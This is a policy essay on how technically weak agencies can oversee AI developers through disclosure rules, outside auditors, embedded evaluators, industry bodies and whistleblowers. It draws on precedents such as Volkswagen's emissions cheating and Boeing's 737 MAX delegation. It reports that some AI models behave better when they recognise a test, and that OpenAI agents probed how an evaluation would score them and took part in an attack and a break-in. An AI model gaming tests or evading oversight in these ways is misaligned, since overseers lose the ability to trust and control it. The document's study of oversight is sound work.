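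Companies can game both disclosure rules and supervision. A disclosure rule has fixed thresholds and categories, so a company can keep a model just below the computing power threshold, describe an incident so that it falls outside the definition, or assess a danger under a different heading. Supervisors can get around these tactics by asking questions the company did not expect. But supervisors are more vulnerable to capture, and nobody else sees the company's material, so nobody else can correct them.

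Disclosure laws require less expertise from the agency than supervision does, at least for some tasks. A clerk can check that a company has published a required document, and a lawyer can compare two documents for contradictions, but neither can tell whether a safety test was any good. Supervisors need to know enough to follow up on a company's answers, and New York's department would have to learn a great deal about AI before its experience with banks became much use. When companies disclose information publicly, outsiders can supply some of the missing knowledge for free, but they choose what to look at and can't demand the records behind a claim.

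A technically weak agency would therefore do better to start with disclosure, provided it can also question companies. The agency should make companies publish their promises, when they kept them, and how many times they lost control of a model. Companies can file the technical details privately. When a published answer looks wrong, an official should be able to demand the supporting document within a set number of days, a power that the AI Office has but California's emergency office lacks.

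## Using outside examiners in place of agency expertise

An official who obtains the record of a safety test still has to decide whether the test was any good. An agency that cannot judge this can rely on someone who can, much as a court relies on an expert witness. The examiner might be the developer's own engineers, a paid auditor, a nonprofit evaluator, an industry body or an employee who reports wrongdoing. The agency then needs less knowledge of AI, but it has to learn enough about the examiner to decide whether to trust the report, because a careless or compromised examiner may also write a reassuring one.

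Suppose one AI model in five has a serious flaw, and an examiner finds 80% of such flaws and reports every one it finds. A clean report from this examiner lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. If the examiner instead hides half the flaws it finds so that the developer will hire it again, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%. An official may not be able to tell the two reports apart, but can find out who chose the examiner, who paid it and who could end its contract.

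A developer can also get a misleading result from honest examiners. If it privately hires three examiners who each find 80% of flaws, a flawed model has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report, which the developer can publish while keeping the others secret. Anthropic proposed a system in June 2026 for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers to prevent such "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder. The proposal would also require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. Hiring someone creates a financial tie, so this requirement would work best if developers paid into a public fund that paid the evaluators.

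### When the firm picks its own auditor

The best evidence for such a fund comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment there. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

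For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants then polluted less. An AI agency could assign auditors and manage a fund without technical staff. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because AI testers have no agreed measurement comparable to a probe's reading of chimney emissions.

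| Examiner | Who chooses and can dismiss it | Who pays | Usual access | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's staff acting for the regulator | The firm, sometimes with the agency's approval | The firm | Nearly everything | The firm's managers and the agency |
| Paid auditor | The firm, unless the agency assigns one | The firm | Whatever the contract allows | The firm's board, and sometimes the agency |
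| Nonprofit evaluator | The firm, if the work needs its permission | Donors, often with free computing from the firm | Whatever the firm offers, plus public products | The firm and the public |
| Industry body under public oversight | Its board, under rules the agency approves | Member firms | Whatever its rules require | Its board and the agency |
| Employee who reports wrongdoing | Nobody chooses; the firm can dismiss the employee | The firm, through a salary | Whatever the job involves | Managers, the agency or the press |

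### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying that a new aircraft is safe. Under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose these employees itself, and they reported to its managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

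As Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA went from delegating 28 of 87 certification plans to the company to delegating 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that taking back all the work it had delegated would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of an important part of this change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines.

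A House committee found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety concerns and had not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation was not the only cause of the crashes. Boeing had also misjudged how quickly pilots would respond to the fault, and American manufacturers had used delegation for decades while flying became much safer. But the FAA had left itself with too few people to notice when the arrangement was failing. Congress has since required the agency to approve each employee who acts on its behalf.

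An AI agency would be tempted to delegate for the same reasons. A developer's engineers know its models better than anyone else, but many own shares that would lose value if a release were late. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an "FAA for AI" that could block model releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would have authority that most AI testers lack, but if it had only a few dozen specialists, it might soon be approving the developers' own assessments.

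### The road test that caught Volkswagen

A university team helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating for about $50,000. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads, using portable equipment carried in the cars. The team found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

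The researchers published their results in May 2014 but could not explain them. The regulator had its own engineers and laboratory, so it could repeat the tests and reject Volkswagen's excuses. Volkswagen recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. California and the federal environmental agency then threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the cheating, against managers' instructions, and the company formally admitted it in September. Software in about 11 million cars worldwide had turned on full emissions controls only when it detected a laboratory test. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims.

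Volkswagen did not choose, pay or supervise the team that tested its cars, and could not dismiss it. The team also got around the cheating software by measuring the cars in ordinary use. That success is encouraging for AI oversight, since some AI models also behave better when they recognise a test. Researchers with ordinary accounts can compare a model's behaviour in everyday work with the developer's claims in its system card.

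The comparison is imperfect. A car's owner can drive it anywhere without the manufacturer knowing, but an AI developer runs the model on its own computers and can close a tester's account. The researchers could also compare their figures with a legal limit, and few such limits exist for AI. Even with this advantage, 16 months passed between the publication of the results and the admission, and an AI developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

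### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR had much better access to OpenAI in August 2026 than the university team had to Volkswagen, but much less freedom. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

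On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they had collaborated or concealed anything. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

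Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

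To test whether the final set of records was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find who had written each. From this, they estimated that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An official could ask any examiner for a check like this and understand the result without being able to interpret the records.

The investigation established how many agents had taken part and that about 95% of them ran on a research model OpenAI had not meant to release. It also corrected a group of state attorneys general, who had written that the agents were looking for an answer key. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Officials could hardly have worked this out from press reports and OpenAI's first statements.

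The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers, and they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Their agreement excluded from review the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and planned fixes. California's lawsuit depends largely on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the state can't find the answer in METR's report.

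The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the analysis agents lying but could not rule it out. An agency should therefore ask which AI systems an examiner used, and preferably require a second analysis with a model from a different developer.

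OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators also revised the report in response to its comments on emphasis and tone. They were free to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and wrote that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Their openness makes the report more credible, but an examiner that relies on developers to invite it back is not fully independent, even if it takes no fee.

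An agency must also check whether an examiner can protect what it learns. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a digital key from it in March 2026 and used AI models for three weeks. The developer had provided this usage, worth about $600,000, for free, so no bill alerted anyone. Separately, METR accidentally left some sensitive model output accessible to outsiders, though it believes the attackers did not obtain it. METR has since hired a head of security and tightened its controls. It showed the disclosure to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor changes to the wording.

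### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

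Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The companies then had to negotiate the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

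On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

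Anthropic sorts outside examiners into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Examiners in the middle tier can publish without permission, but those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, started in the lowest tier. An official who reads that "independent experts" reviewed a model should therefore ask which tier they were in.

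METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic suggest what such access can achieve. For a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its safety argument, but METR could not publish the answers. A technically weak agency could ask for the same checklist and punish false answers, even if it could not test the assumptions itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report and explained the differences, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed as Anthropic prepared revisions.

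The new arrangement still involves only six people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Federal Reserve's teams for the largest American banks were about three times as large, even though banks change their products less often than AI developers do.

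If an embedded examiner costs $500,000 a year, placing six at each of five developers would cost $15 million a year, more than the American testing centre's $10 million appropriation. Placing 20 at each would cost $50 million. A team that did one investigation a month on the scale of METR's in August would also use $4.8 million worth of computing a year. The developers could easily afford these sums, but an agency should collect the money and decide how to spend it.

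Independence is the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the relationship, as it ended its promise to pause. Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR also keeps its team there separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions are sensible, but METR has no duty to report to an agency. A law could require METR to send officials an unredacted copy of each report and prohibit the developer from dismissing METR without the officials' consent.

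*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for legislation that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. According to InfoCom's Greek summary, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Even that would have more than doubled the time METR's investigators had at OpenAI, but 14 days is short for an examiner who has to request data, find gaps in it and ask again.

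In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first proposal. A company in the lead may gain from rules that slow everyone down. This is a good reason for officials to write the evaluators' terms themselves, but it does not make the evaluators less useful.

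### Hassabis's industry body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposes an industry body instead, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and most brokers that deal with the public must join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

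The AI body would have a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The industry would probably provide most of its money, so that it could pay for specialists and computing. It would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessments worked, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

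In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios that he wanted his proposed AI watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the idea soon gained significant support. A body that paid industry salaries could solve the hiring problem that makes government agencies technically weak, and it could compare all developers' models using the same tests.

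The independence of the body Hassabis proposes would depend on how it was funded. FINRA would lose little income if one average firm among its 3,000 stopped paying, but a body funded equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Any developer could threaten to leave during the voluntary stage. A compulsory levy would solve this. Hassabis also wants the developers consulted on the first tests, which could help them train their models to pass. He recognises this danger and says the body should eventually write its own secret tests.

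American nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's safety. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes the institute's success partly to the companies' belief that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. The institute could also rely on the federal nuclear regulator to act against a company that ignored it. AI developers share some of the risk from one another's failures, since Anthropic as well as OpenAI was subpoenaed over the Hugging Face attack. But they compete for the same customers far more directly than electricity companies did, and a public agency would still need enough expertise to recognise when the industry body was too lenient with its members.

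### OpenAI's call for independent audits

According to Reuters' account of its September position, OpenAI wants developers and outside assessors to agree on scope and access before testing begins, and wants assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. The assessors would control their own findings, while the developer could protect sensitive information. These rules would improve on an audit that a company arranges in private and summarises itself, but they would still let the developer choose the assessor and negotiate what the assessor may see.

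Negotiating the scope first can be useful because both sides then know what the examiner did not look at. But the agreed scope can exclude the most important question, as METR's investigation showed. An official with no technical knowledge could at least compare the agreed questions with those the agency needs answered. If nobody has asked whether the safeguards worked, the agency can commission a separate examination of that question.

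The White House adopted a similar approach in a September 2026 accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, which would report to a committee of the company's board, so an agency might learn nothing from an audit unless the company chose to share the results. The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

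Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this arrangement a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit if governments required accredited auditors, but the question is fair. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the United States created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies' accounts. California's new register of AI auditors could become a first step towards something similar if the state also checks the quality of the auditors' work.

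### Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees can know about a problem long before an outside examiner arrives. They don't need the company to let them in, and they may be able to identify the document that proves their claim. In one meeting, a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials what they could not learn from road tests. But an employee sees only part of the company and may misunderstand the rest, so officials have to check the employee's claims against records or other witnesses.

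Employees also depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator will learn less if employees think that talking to evaluators could get them fired.

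METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and Anthropic has told employees they may share most information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. A law could go further than SB 53 by protecting anyone, whatever their role, who answers an approved examiner's questions in good faith.

Officials can also reward employees who report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same formula would be a weak incentive under SB 53, because 30% of the law's maximum penalty for one violation is only $300,000. An AI researcher might lose more than that by leaving a developer before it goes public. Legal protection and a quick response from officials would probably matter more.

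### What the agency must still know

An agency can estimate how many flaws its examiners missed by having two teams test the same model separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds 12 serious flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Since it found 10, the model probably has about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4 undiscovered. The true number will be higher if both teams overlook the same kinds of flaw, and someone with technical knowledge still has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same flaw.

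The agency can also test an examiner by asking another expert to plant flaws in a model and seeing how many the examiner finds. The agency needs officials who can discuss AI competently, write the examiner's questions, notice when a developer has narrowed them, and understand a dissenting view. A smaller number should be able to repeat a test themselves, as California's engineers did with Volkswagen's cars.

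An office as small as the one that enforces SB 53 may not be able to employ even a few such testers. It could ask the UK's AI Security Institute or a university to repeat a sample of an examiner's work, if the developer is required to give them access. The office would still need to make the final decision, since an examiner can estimate a model's danger but has no public authority to decide how much danger is acceptable.
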